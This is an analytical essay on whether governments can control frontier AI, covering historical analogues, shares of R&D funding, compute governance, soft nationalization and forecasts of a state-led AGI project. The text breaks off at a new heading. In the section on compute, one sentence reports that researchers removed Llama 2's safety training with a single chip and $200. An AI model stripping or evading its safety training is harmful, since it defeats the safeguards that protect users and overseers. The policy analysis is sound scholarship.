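# Is frontier AI outside government control? Private funding, open publication and public data against chips, export controls and law

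## What government control means, and how earlier technologies were run

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the research and training that produce them. In the United States, private companies do nearly all of this work, mostly with private money. Many writers therefore say that AI differs from nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the early internet, which governments paid for and, in these writers' view, controlled. Others reply that a government can control a technology without paying for it or owning it. In practice, they disagree about whether a government could stop frontier AI work, slow it down, steer it or get access to the results if it wanted to.

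The claim about earlier technologies predates the current AI boom. In 2018, Axios' *A power shift in AI funding may hobble the U.S.* listed semiconductors, cryptography, the internet, GPS and mobile phones as products of American military research money, and contrasted them with AI, where most of the funding came from impatient private investors. The contrast has some merit, but these technologies had quite different histories, and a government that funds a technology does not always own it or have the power to stop it.

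### Paying, owning and controlling

Funding is the money that pays for the work. Ownership is legal title to the laboratories, the machines and the results. Government control is a state's power to stop, delay, direct or gain access to the work, whether or not the state funds or owns it.

DuPont's work on the atomic bomb shows how the three can be split between a company and the state. In 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the US Army, wanted the chemical company to build and operate the plutonium works. DuPont hesitated because its engineers thought regular production by 1945 was unlikely and its leaders feared new accusations of war profiteering. According to *DuPont Company*, part of the Department of Energy's history of the project, the eventual contract covered costs plus a fee of one dollar, gave the government all patent rights and protected DuPont against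 losses. DuPont insisted on full charge and got it. It managed the design, construction and daily running of the plant at Hanford, Washington, while the government paid, took the results and decided whether to build the plant at all.

The state's control had a limit, though, and officials twice bargained with DuPont instead of commandeering it. In September 1945 DuPont asked Groves to find another operator. The Secretary of War pleaded with the company's president to stay, but he declined, and DuPont left the following year. When the government wanted new reactors in 1950, DuPont again set terms, requiring full responsibility for the plant and a letter from President Truman confirming that the project mattered to national security.

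*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes the US government as a largely hands-off funder of the early internet. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for the early contracts and test networks, but let the engineers decide how the network should work and how to share what they learned. The engineers published the core protocols in 1974. Much later, the government asked the Internet Engineering Task Force, the standards body that maintains the protocols, to change them to make lawful access to communications easier, and the task force refused.

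A government can also control a technology it neither funded nor owns. Until the late 1990s, export rules let the US government restrict encryption products that private firms had written at their own expense. Nor does funding an invention reliably give the government ownership of it. SSTI's *Useful Stats* cites a Government Accountability Office report which found that funding recipients keep ownership of most federally funded inventions.

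Nationalization of AI companies can be hard or soft. In hard nationalization, the state takes ownership or direct management of a company. In soft nationalization, the company stays in private hands while the state gains increasing control over it through rules, contracts, equity stakes and security orders.

### What a frontier model needs

A frontier model has four basic inputs: money, people, data and compute. Money pays for the other three. Researchers devise the training methods and publish some of them. Data are the text, code, images and other material the model learns from, much of it from the public internet. Compute is the processing power that trains the model and later runs it, supplied by specialised chips in data centres. Training produces the model weights, which are the numbers the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model.

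A government might try to control any of these AI inputs, but some are harder to control than others. Vermeer compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that governments have far more trouble controlling software and knowledge than physical things. Compute is the one AI input that an inspector can find in a building and count.

### Four programmes the state paid for

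The US government paid for all the examples cited most often in this debate, but they differ a good deal in the other columns.

| Programme | Who paid | Who did the work | Who could stop it | When control loosened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | US Army | Companies and universities under contract | President and Army | Little at home; the American monopoly ended with the Soviet test of 1949 |
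| Apollo | NASA, with money from Congress | Mostly industrial contractors | President and Congress | Never; the government ended the landings in 1972 |
| ARPANET and the internet | ARPA, later the National Science Foundation and other agencies | Universities and research organisations | The funding agencies, in the early years | Open protocols from 1974; private backbone from 1995 |
| GPS | Defense Department | Contractors under military direction | The military | Civilian use from the 1980s, with a full-quality signal from 2000; the military still runs it |

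The Manhattan Project comes closest to the popular picture of government control. It had cost nearly $2 billion by 1946, or about 0.3% of GDP over 1943–45 on the scientist Vaclav Smil's figures. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material and related technical information, and forbade exchanges with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy. The US monopoly lasted three more years. Failures of secrecy were irreversible, as Vermeer notes, and a determined country could repeat the research without stealing anything. Governments had more success controlling fissile material, weapons tests and missiles, which they could monitor. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 nations might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired it, and one of those, South Africa, gave it up.

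Apollo had much the same structure with less secrecy. NASA set the goal and paid firms such as North American Aviation and Grumman to build the spacecraft. It was the only buyer for Grumman's lunar module. The government hardly needed a legal power to halt the work because it could stop paying, which is how it cancelled the last planned landings. This control depends on being the only buyer, so it works poorly on an AI company with commercial customers.

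GPS is unusual because the government opened it to everyone but kept control of it. Until May 2000, the military deliberately degraded the civilian signal. Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026) cites a 2019 estimate that GPS had brought the American private sector $1.4 trillion in benefits, about 90% of it after 2010. This private use has not given users any say over the satellites.

The internet was under government control for its first decades at most, and even the early internet is a poor example of a technology the state held tightly. Its founding ideas arose separately at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, at RAND and at Britain's National Physical Laboratory between 1961 and 1967. In the 1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran the main backbone network, told its regional networks to look for commercial customers, and encouraged private firms to build their own long-distance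 networks. In 1995 it stopped funding the backbone and private operators took over. Officials gave up control deliberately, and later recovered some of it by regulating the physical equipment that carries the traffic.

### Technologies that began elsewhere

Many important technologies began outside state programmes. Karl Benz's automobile of 1886, the Wright brothers' airplane and the first laser, in 1960, came from private inventors or laboratories. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, then voluntarily suspended some experiments because they were worried about the risks. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed on how to resume, and the US government guidelines that followed reflected their recommendations.

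A technology's origin does not fix its later relationship with government. The Wrights had no government ties when they built their airplane, yet during the Second World War Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman were all working for the US government. The computer moved the other way, from government backing to private industry. In 1943 the Army backed ENIAC, a room-sized machine, because it needed artillery tables faster than people could calculate them. The historian Matthew Hersch, quoted by Nextgov, says the digital electronic computer would not exist without American government support. The government then became the dominant early buyer of transistors and integrated circuits, and its orders pushed manufacturers to make them cheaper and more reliable. Today's private AI industry uses chips descended from those parts. AI research itself also had early government support, since US defence agencies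 paid for neural-network experiments in the late 1950s.

### How often the US government was in charge

Either side can pick examples that suit it, so a count would help. One exploratory study estimates that 28% of important innovations came about under US government control. It uses a list compiled by the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways, which runs from 1880 to 2023 and covers three kinds of technology that might resemble advanced AI: general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy; ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build; and dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and military applications.

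"Control" means, roughly, that the government could make at least half of the important decisions about a technology's development and deployment. Each case gets a score for government control from 0 to 1. The automobile and the laser score 0, the electronic computer scores 0.33, and the first synthetic virus, from 2002, scores 1. The study also splits the cases by period and by cost. A project counts as costly if its cost, as a share of GDP at the time, would equal more than a billion dollars at today's GDP.

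| Group | Cases | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All innovations | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| Costly projects | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper projects | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

Both differences are in the expected direction, since governments spend freely in wartime and few other bodies can afford the largest projects. But the samples are so small that recoding a single costly project would change the rate for that group from 38% to 25% or 50%. If the cases are treated as independent draws, the gap between war and peace is about one standard error, and the gap between costly and cheaper projects is smaller still, so chance could easily produce either. "War" in this data also means a single period, from 1914 to the end of the Cold War, so anything else peculiar to those decades would look like an effect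 of war. The study found no clear decline over time. Giving the costly projects triple weight, because frontier AI is also expensive, raises the overall rate only to 31%.

A commenter on the study objected in a published comment that the airplane gets a 0 despite the government's enormous role in aviation during the Second World War, and that the decoding of the human genome also gets a 0, although the US government initiated, largely funded and directed the Human Genome Project. The study's author answered that the airplane's score concerns its inventors, the Wrights. The commenter replied that by that logic AI would always count as private, because McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt invented neural networks with minimal government involvement. (The claim of minimal involvement is doubtful, given the defence money of the late 1950s.) The author conceded that the labels are approximate, but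 defended mixing stages of development because nobody knows which stage will prove crucial for AI.

The commenter has the stronger argument, at least on whether a state can stop or direct a technology, because a score for the moment of invention leaves out everything a government did after it took an interest.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a report from the think tank IAPS, applied a clearer test to 35 American innovations. The government "led" a project if it decided whether and when to start and stop the work, and acquired the result. It led 40% of general-purpose technologies, 57% of dual-use technologies, 63% of ambitious scientific ones and 78% of megaprojects (those costing more than 0.1% of US GDP). These shares are much higher than 28%, probably partly because the report excluded technologies that arose abroad, such as the automobile and the steam engine,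 which the US government was never in a position to lead. The government led only 23% of historically significant American AI systems.

The two counts also differ on the role of contractors. In the 28% study, contractors finished only about a fifth of the government-controlled innovations, partly because the study counts everyone on the Manhattan Project as a government employee. The IAPS report found that consortia and private contracts were the most common forms of government-led project. DuPont's history at Hanford lends some support to the IAPS finding.

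Both counts measure how often the government ran the project, which is narrower than government control in the broad sense. The IAPS report describes a hypothetical case in which the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and can halt it, but lets it continue. Under the IAPS test, that is not a government-led project. Neither is a training run that the government stays out of, even if the law then obliges the company to hand over a copy of the model. Yet the government has control in both cases, through its power to halt the work in the first and its right to the finished model in the second. Nobody has counted how often the government could have stepped in, but that number is surely higher.

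The IAPS team also asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy to assume that, by the end of 2035, an American developer builds the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. The participants then estimated the chance that a government-led project will have built and acquired it. Their average was 34%, compared with 59% (range 21% to 88%) from a simple model that gave each reference class equal weight. Neither the historical data nor the discussion changed their first guesses much. Some expected AI to advance too quickly for the government to organise a project in time, and others pointed to tight budgets or a political preference for private firms. They thought a government-led consortium (14%) was much more likely than nationalization (4%) or legal compulsion (3%).

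### The federal share of research spending

The long-term shift in who pays for research and development (R&D) in the United States supports the view that something has changed. *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), from the NSF's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), shows the federal share peaking at 67% in 1964 and falling to 18% by 2022, while the business share rose from 31% to 75%. Business has outspent the federal government every year since 1980. The federal share of about 20% for 2020 often cited in arguments about AI also comes from NCSES, whose *Federally Funded R&D Declines as a Share of GDP and Total R&D* (Anderson and Moris, 2023) gives 21%. The 2024 estimates in NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* imply a share of about 19%.

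Federal R&D funding nearly doubled between 1964 and 2024, from $78 billion to an estimated $148 billion in 2017 dollars, but business funding grew much faster. The federal share also depends on whether development, the expensive work of turning findings into working products, is counted. Without it, the federal government still paid for 34% of American research in 2022, down from 45% in 2010, according to NCSES.

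Where the federal money goes matters more for control. In 1964 companies carried out about $45 billion of federally funded R&D, again in 2017 dollars, while business itself funded roughly $36 billion. The government was the larger funder of industrial research, and a funder can direct the work. In 2024 companies did about $28 billion of federally funded R&D, against $592 billion funded by business. Most federal money now goes to the government's own laboratories and to universities. The research that agencies do in their own facilities is mainly military. NCSES puts the Defense Department's share of it at 77% in the 2025 fiscal year.

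The American share of the world's research has fallen too, though probably by less than one official figure suggests. A 2022 Congressional Research Service report says it fell from 69% in 1960 to 31% in 2020. The 69% has been traced to a diagram that covered only the G7 countries. A recalculation with seven of the ten largest economies gave 52% in 1961 and 39% in 2020.

The shift to private funding has left the US government without the kind of control that NASA had over Grumman. Whether this breaks a historical pattern depends on which technologies AI is compared with. In costly projects with a military purpose, the state usually paid, chose the goal and could cancel the work, even when private firms did nearly all of it. That pattern was weak for important technologies in general, which often had private origins long before AI. Frontier AI is hard to classify because it has the cost and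 military uses of the first group, but its customers and most of its history resemble those of the second.

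## The case that frontier AI lies outside government control

The argument that governments have no hold on frontier AI rests on claims about money, researchers and data. Few writers defend every part of it, but pieced together from people who hold one part or another, it runs as follows:

1. Private capital pays for frontier AI. A government that does not pay cannot steer the work by granting or cutting a budget, as Congress could with Apollo.
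2. Researchers publish their methods. The best of them can choose their employer and want others to read their work, so a company that forbids publication loses them to one that allows it. No government can then keep the methods secret.
3. The training data come from the open internet, which anyone can copy, so a government cannot withhold the raw material as it can withhold uranium.
4. Therefore, the state has no hold on frontier AI.

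Compute, the remaining input, is missing from this list, and critics of the argument usually begin with it.

### Why private money was enough

Buchanan and Collins (2025), two former Biden White House officials, list nuclear weapons, space travel, stealth systems, personal computing and the internet in *The AI Grand Bargain* as technologies that came directly from US government efforts or relied on heavy public funding. They concede that AI also has roots in government-funded science, but say that scaling it up "has been essentially a private-sector activity".

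Their explanation is that the state had to pay for nuclear weapons and spaceflight because neither had an immediate market, whereas AI companies quickly found paying users. Capital markets then funded AI projects on a scale that would once have needed a government. AI also ran on cloud computing, which private companies had mastered and the government had not.

In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan went further and called AI probably the first revolutionary technology since the railroad to come almost exclusively from the private sector. That claim is too strong, because the automobile and the airplane also had private origins. But he is right that the government was "cutting the check" for nuclear and space work even when companies did it.

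Private spending on AI in the United States is much larger than federal spending. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts federal spending on nondefense AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025 and private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. The comparison leaves out military research and mixes two years, but the private figure is about 33 times the federal one, so correcting either flaw is unlikely to close the gap.

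Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, an essay for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, argues that the state has lost its role in designing the technology as well as in funding it. By her account, the Defense Department set the research agenda for the early internet, federal agencies defined its protocols and universities built it. (In Vermeer's history, however, the government left most technical choices to the engineers.) When companies rushed in during the 1990s, they built on this publicly designed foundation, so regulation, standards and procurement still worked. AI companies built their own foundation, and industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024.

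Kim regrets this mainly because governments can no longer tell where the technology is going. The companies cannot predict very far ahead either, because they often learn what a larger model can do only after building it.

### Why code and know-how are hard to contain

Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that for about a decade before ChatGPT, technology companies lured academics away from universities with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. In a January 2016 email quoted in TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called sharing everything the right strategy, at least in the short term, "for recruitment purposes".

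Once researchers publish, their rivals can use the results. In 2021 Tim Dettmers, then at the University of Washington, published a way to train and run models on less powerful hardware, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later cited his paper when explaining how it built its models (Mims, 2025, *The Manhattan Project Was Secret. Should America's AI Work Be Too?*). The investor Anjney Midha told Mims that America became the centre of AI innovation only because of its "ethos of open publishing", and that secrecy would now cut American laboratories off from research in the rest of the world. Another investor, Vinod Khosla, has compared open release to sharing the details of the Manhattan Project.

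Both sides often compare AI with nuclear technology. In May 2026 the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett used the comparison to argue for nationalizing parts of the AI industry. A reply, The Business Times' *Who should own AI?*, objected that a state can fence a reactor and inspect an enrichment plant, whereas AI consists of code, models and know-how that have already spread through universities, open repositories and millions of laptops. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move across the world and leave very little trace. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that the nuclear analogy encourages too much hope of controlling the spread of models.

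In an interview excerpted by Mind Matters, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen recalls asking Biden administration officials how they could possibly control open-source AI when it is "just math and code on the internet". By his account, they answered that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to mathematics. Only Andreessen's side of the conversation is public. If he remembers it correctly, the officials accepted that open-source AI is math and code but still thought the government could control it.

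### Present fact, forecast or ideal

Someone who says AI is outside government control may be describing the present, predicting the future or saying how things ought to be. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others, and can even count against them.

In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, made the boldest descriptive claim. They wrote that, outside China, a handful of companies control what AI models can do, who can use them and where. Bremmer put it more briefly in GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, saying that the private sector currently controls every aspect of AI.

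They also predicted that the AI revolution "will take place outside government" whether a few companies keep their lead or cheap open models spread everywhere. One reason was that European rules for earlier digital technologies took a decade or more to arrive. Another was that models can be copied, as when Meta's Llama-1 leaked onto the internet within days of its debut. They conceded that the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips, but argued that running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training one, so chip controls can do little to stop existing models from spreading. Their firmest forecast covered only "the next few years".

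The exception for China is a problem for the step-by-step argument. Bremmer and Suleyman thought the Chinese state might keep control because it has integrated technology companies into the state. But DeepSeek also publishes its methods, and Chinese developers can collect the same public data from the internet. If China's government still controls its companies, other governments' lack of control must be due at least partly to their laws and politics, which they can change.

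Leung (2019) started from similar facts in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* but predicted the opposite. Her Oxford thesis accepts that global companies drive the technology, that private capital increasingly funds the leading laboratories, and that researchers see themselves as part of an international culture. But after studying aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, she expected researchers to lose political influence and state control to grow, through tools such as export controls. Three years later, the US government imposed its first broad controls on advanced AI chips. This supports only one of several parts of her prediction, but it shows that private funding and an open research culture do not necessarily prevent state control.

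Bremmer has since changed his emphasis. GZERO Media's *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question* introduces his 2025 essay on the "frightening fusion" of technology companies' power with state power. Either side could dominate such a fusion, but it is hard to call it a revolution outside government.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the clearest argument that frontier AI should stay outside government control. Writing in 2026, he opposes both hard and soft nationalization, and counts profit-sharing partnerships with the government as soft nationalization. He thinks officials would replace market competition with political favouritism and use their stakes to influence models' output. He compares this to airline regulation under the Civil Aeronautics Board, which the economist Alfred Kahn found so captured by the airlines that he helped abolish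 it.

Thierer's warnings assume that the state can gain control over AI companies. He points out that the Trump administration took equity stakes or special "golden shares" in a dozen companies, including Intel and U.S. Steel, and used its U.S. Steel stake to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. If such pressure would work on AI companies, as he fears, then AI is within the government's reach. His evidence therefore supports the claim that the government should hold back, but weakens the claim that frontier AI lies outside its control.

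The other writers want more government involvement. Kim's model is the regulation of genetically modified organisms in the 1990s, when governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply and who had to prove that they were safe, without building rival biotechnology programmes. The Business Times rejects state ownership for nearly the whole industry but accepts that the nuclear analogy has some force for frontier models. It wants mandatory testing of high-risk systems and wants the state to "hold the keys" to the few that could cause a catastrophe. Buchanan and Collins think the purely private approach is reaching its limits because companies now need help that only the state can give. Buchanan also helped to bring in the chip controls, so he almost certainly thinks the government has some control.

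### What each step takes for granted

The argument from private funding assumes that a state can control only what it funds. But governments also license, inspect and prohibit things they never paid for, as the American export rules on encryption showed. RAND's comparison of earlier technologies lists private use and controllable physical assets as separate characteristics, and a technology can have both. The assumption would fail if a government stopped, delayed or redirected a privately funded frontier project against the company's wishes. Voluntary cooperation would be weaker evidence of control, since a company can withdraw it. Private funding might also depend on government, if investors will only back companies that have government contracts or support.

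The publication step depends on researchers' bargaining power. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, says that early leaders in machine learning consciously created the field's norm of openness, so their successors can abandon it. In the passage about recruitment, Sutskever also wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. OpenAI (2024) quoted that part when it answered Elon Musk's lawsuit, but cut the words about recruitment. Semafor reported that after ChatGPT's release the top companies began asking employees to keep their work secret, and in some cases to stop publishing. If those companies could still hire and keep the researchers they wanted, employers either never had to allow publication or no longer have to.

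A company that publishes may still hold back what matters most. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A laboratory can describe a method in a paper while keeping its code and model weights to itself. The argument from open publication therefore works only if a competent outsider could rebuild the model from what is published. It also depends on the government's aim, since publication makes it harder to keep knowledge from a foreign rival but does not prevent a government from halting a training run in its own country.

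The argument holds for data only if frontier models depend on data from the open internet and the internet stays open. Kim lists both training data and models among the things that private firms built. If she is right, the valuable part is a company asset, and a government may be able to demand it or restrict its use. Governments also hold data, and an article in War on the Rocks urges the Defense Department to release some of its data sets to speed up AI research. Baig and Annett start from the public origin of the data but draw a conclusion about ownership, that the public deserves a share of the profits. The argument about data would fail if leading models relied heavily on private or purpose-made data, or if a regulator or court made a developer stop using data it had already collected. It might also matter less than it seems. Buchanan argued in 2020 that policymakers should pay less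 attention to data and more to computing power.

Even if all three steps are true, the conclusion follows only if budgets, secrecy and data are a state's only possible means of control. A government that can deny a company chips, or make it obey an order to stop, has another. Bremmer and Suleyman reply that chip controls cannot recall trained models. That reply is strong for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but weaker for the next frontier model, which still has to be trained on a great many chips. There would be clear evidence against the conclusion if a developer fell behind because a government denied it chips, or obeyed an order to halt work it wanted to continue. A developer that ignored such an order without consequences, or matched the frontier without controlled chips, would be evidence for it.

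The conclusion is also about "the state" in general, though governments differ in their powers. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation. A small country with no chip industry and no AI developers might have no control over frontier AI even if the United States had a lot.

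## The case that governments can control AI without owning it

People who think governments can control frontier AI mostly accept that private companies fund and build it. They disagree about whether the state would exert control through the supply of chips, through rules and contracts that bind domestic companies, or by eventually running AI development itself.

### Control through chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, make the fullest case for governing AI through chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that frontier models need large amounts of compute, and that compute is much easier to govern than any other input.

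The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years. The computing power a dollar could buy doubled only about every two years, so developers got much of the growth by spending more and connecting more chips. Every frontier developer therefore needs a very large cluster of chips. Sastry and colleagues think four properties allow governments to control such clusters.

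Governments can detect large clusters of AI chips. In 2024 a leading AI supercomputer held tens of thousands of chips, drew as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes, and could fill a building the size of several football fields. It needed permits and was visible in satellite images. Outsiders can rarely tell who has a dataset or a training method, because each is just a file. Most large data centres also run ordinary computing, so a government that found one would still need the owner to report what the chips were doing.

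Compute is also excludable: whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, by switching them off if necessary. Most developers rent their chips, so a cloud company can cut them off. Chips running one customer's work are unavailable to anyone else. A published paper, by contrast, can easily be copied, even after the original is taken down. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

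The third property is quantifiability. An inspector can count chips and measure their speed, but has no comparable unit for talent. A law can therefore set a numerical threshold for computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations.

Finally, few companies can make the chips, so their supply has chokepoints that data lacks. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the kind most used for AI. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relied on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that loses access cannot quickly replace them.

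Sastry and colleagues rated each input, and the finished model, on all four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

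These ratings are judgements, and they show a less stark contrast than the surrounding text does. Algorithms get "low" for excludability, but data and trained models get "medium", presumably because a company can keep them secret until someone publishes, leaks or steals them. Trained models also get "high" for concentration, because few companies can build the best ones. A government could therefore pressure those companies as well as the chip supply.

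Some proposals for governing AI through compute are modest, such as keeping a registry of chips or requiring cloud companies to report large training runs. Others would build the controls into the hardware. A chip might stop working unless a regulator renewed its digital licence, or a large training run might start only after several parties had approved it, as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues call these hardware ideas highly speculative and disagree among themselves about which of their proposals would be desirable.

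They also concede that better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of reaching any given level of ability each year, and that developers may learn to split training across many smaller data centres, which would be harder to spot. The frontier will still need huge clusters as long as larger models keep getting better, but a government that can control a capability when it first appears may lose control of it a few years later.

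Some dangerous models may never need a large cluster. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Modifying a finished model takes even less compute. Researchers used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2. Countries cut off from chips can smuggle them, rent them abroad or try to build a separate supply chain. A government with the power to withhold compute could also use that power to spy on people or entrench itself.

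Bremmer and Suleyman object that running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training one. That is true of a single copy, which might need a few dozen, but serving a popular model to the public takes thousands. Amazon's cloud business estimated that running trained models made up 90% of its AI workload. Chip controls could therefore limit how widely people use a leaked model, even though they could not stop a small group from running it.

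### Soft nationalization

The soft-nationalization thesis, first published in 2024, is a prediction that the US government will tighten its control over American AI companies step by step as security concerns grow, and will take ownership only as a last resort. Its proponents did not recommend any of these steps. They expect them because they think private American companies lead the field, advanced AI will affect the balance of military power, and Washington treats military and technological superiority as a top priority.

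They gave several reasons to doubt that the government would merge the companies into a single state project:

- Officials would worry that ending competition between the companies would cost America its lead.
- Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories were so tightly bound up with the rest of their business that separating them would be hard.
- Shareholders would lose heavily, and the companies would fight a takeover in court and in Congress.
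- The government could probably meet its security needs without owning anything.

The last reason is the strongest, because a government with an easier way to get what it wants has little reason to fight over ownership. The proponents listed 13 groups of policy levers, which fall into four areas. In each area, the levers range from ordinary regulation to something close to a takeover.

| Area | Milder levers | Stronger levers | American precedent |
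|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Monitoring, resident inspectors | Board seats, government-approved executives | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
| Operations | Reports on training runs, checks on customers | Licences for large training runs, research bans, state allocation of compute | Moratorium on gain-of-function research |
| Security | Cybersecurity rules, staff clearances | Classified research, travel limits, power to shut down a model | Classification of stealth technology |
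| Finance | Minority stakes, special taxes | Majority stake, full purchase | General Motors, 2009; Conrail, 1976 |

A government's full purchase of an AI company is hard nationalization by any definition, while a reporting rule is ordinary regulation. One early critic pointed out that most American industries are heavily regulated without anyone calling them nationalized, and the proponents agreed that the label fits the milder levers badly. If any new reporting rule counts as soft nationalization, the thesis can hardly turn out false, so it is a definite prediction only if it is about stronger levers, such as licences for training runs.

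Another critic thought the proponents were treating AI as a normal technology. The critic argued that a government seriously frightened of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would find ways around the legal and economic obstacles. The proponents replied that politicians might take three to five years to become that worried and would try many of the smaller measures in the meantime. If so, soft nationalization could be a stage on the way to a takeover, and the two predictions differ partly in timing.

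Proponents of the thesis also expected Washington to avoid slowing American AI research unless rivals such as China agreed to slow down too. If they are right, the government might be able to stop frontier work but use its power mostly to direct that work, guard it and gain access to it.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) develops this idea in three stages. In the first, visibility, the government learns what the companies are doing through reports, model tests and disclosure of large clusters. In the second, conditional permission, it gains a say over some releases, who may use the riskiest capabilities and whether a company may publish model weights. In the third, operational integration, companies develop some models in classified settings and depend on defence contracts, while the government directs part of their computing capacity and gives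 them priority for chips and power. Hard nationalization becomes a serious option only if these stages fail or a crisis occurs.

Four triggers could push Washington to the third stage or past it:

1. A model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, for example in hacking or biology, especially if its own developer says that a general release would be unsafe.
2. Regulators find out too late about a major training run or a jump in ability.
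3. The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand assured access.
4. A rival makes a breakthrough, or joins frontier models to its weapons or intelligence systems in a way that threatens the American lead.

The Cairo Review sees an early version of the first trigger in Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. In mid-2026 the Review judged that the United States was "not close to formal nationalization" but that soft nationalization was already under way.

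But events have not followed the stages in order. Anthropic's models were already running in classified government systems, a third-stage development, while the June 2026 executive order still left pre-release testing voluntary. The government had also temporarily restricted access to another Anthropic model, Fable 5, before anyone had settled who had the authority to do so. The stages may work better as a list of kinds of control than as a timetable.

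### The forecast of a state-led project

In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site.

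Aschenbrenner's model for how this would happen was the atomic bomb. A few physicists saw the possibility early, and officials largely ignored them. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941, once most of the relevant scientists believed a bomb was possible. Aschenbrenner thought AI would follow the same course, and that a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories would persuade Washington to act. He also pointed to Covid, when the US government went from near-indifference to spending trillions within weeks.

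He gave three reasons why ordinary regulation would not be enough. He argued that no company could protect its model weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service without government help, and that this help would mean strict vetting and constant monitoring of staff. He thought it unacceptable for a chief executive to have sole command of what might be the most powerful weapon ever built. He also expected safety decisions to come so fast, and on such unclear evidence, that a regulator working through formal rules could not keep up.

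These reasons support close government control more than they support merging the companies. Officials could vet staff and guard data centres while leaving the companies separate, as they do with defence contractors. Aschenbrenner himself said the project need not involve literal nationalization and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. His proposal is therefore close to the Cairo Review's third stage. The main difference is that he expected one merged effort with a single chain of command.

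His deadline has not passed. He wrote that the project would be under way by "late 26/27/28", a period that had only just begun in October 2026. The leading companies had not merged by then, and Congress had not appropriated anything like trillions of dollars for a merger. He expected alarming demonstrations, possibly of autonomous hacking, before Washington changed its mind, and Mythos arguably fits. But he also expected companies worth $10 trillion by about 2026, whereas Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) implies that Nvidia was worth roughly half that in June.

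Washington's first response after it became alarmed was a voluntary testing scheme, which is more awkward evidence for him because he had called a state project the only plausible response. He could fairly answer that the government was slow in 1939 too. Futurism reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in early 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem very likely "on the current trajectory". The forecasters the IAPS team consulted were also doubtful.

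### The argument over public ownership

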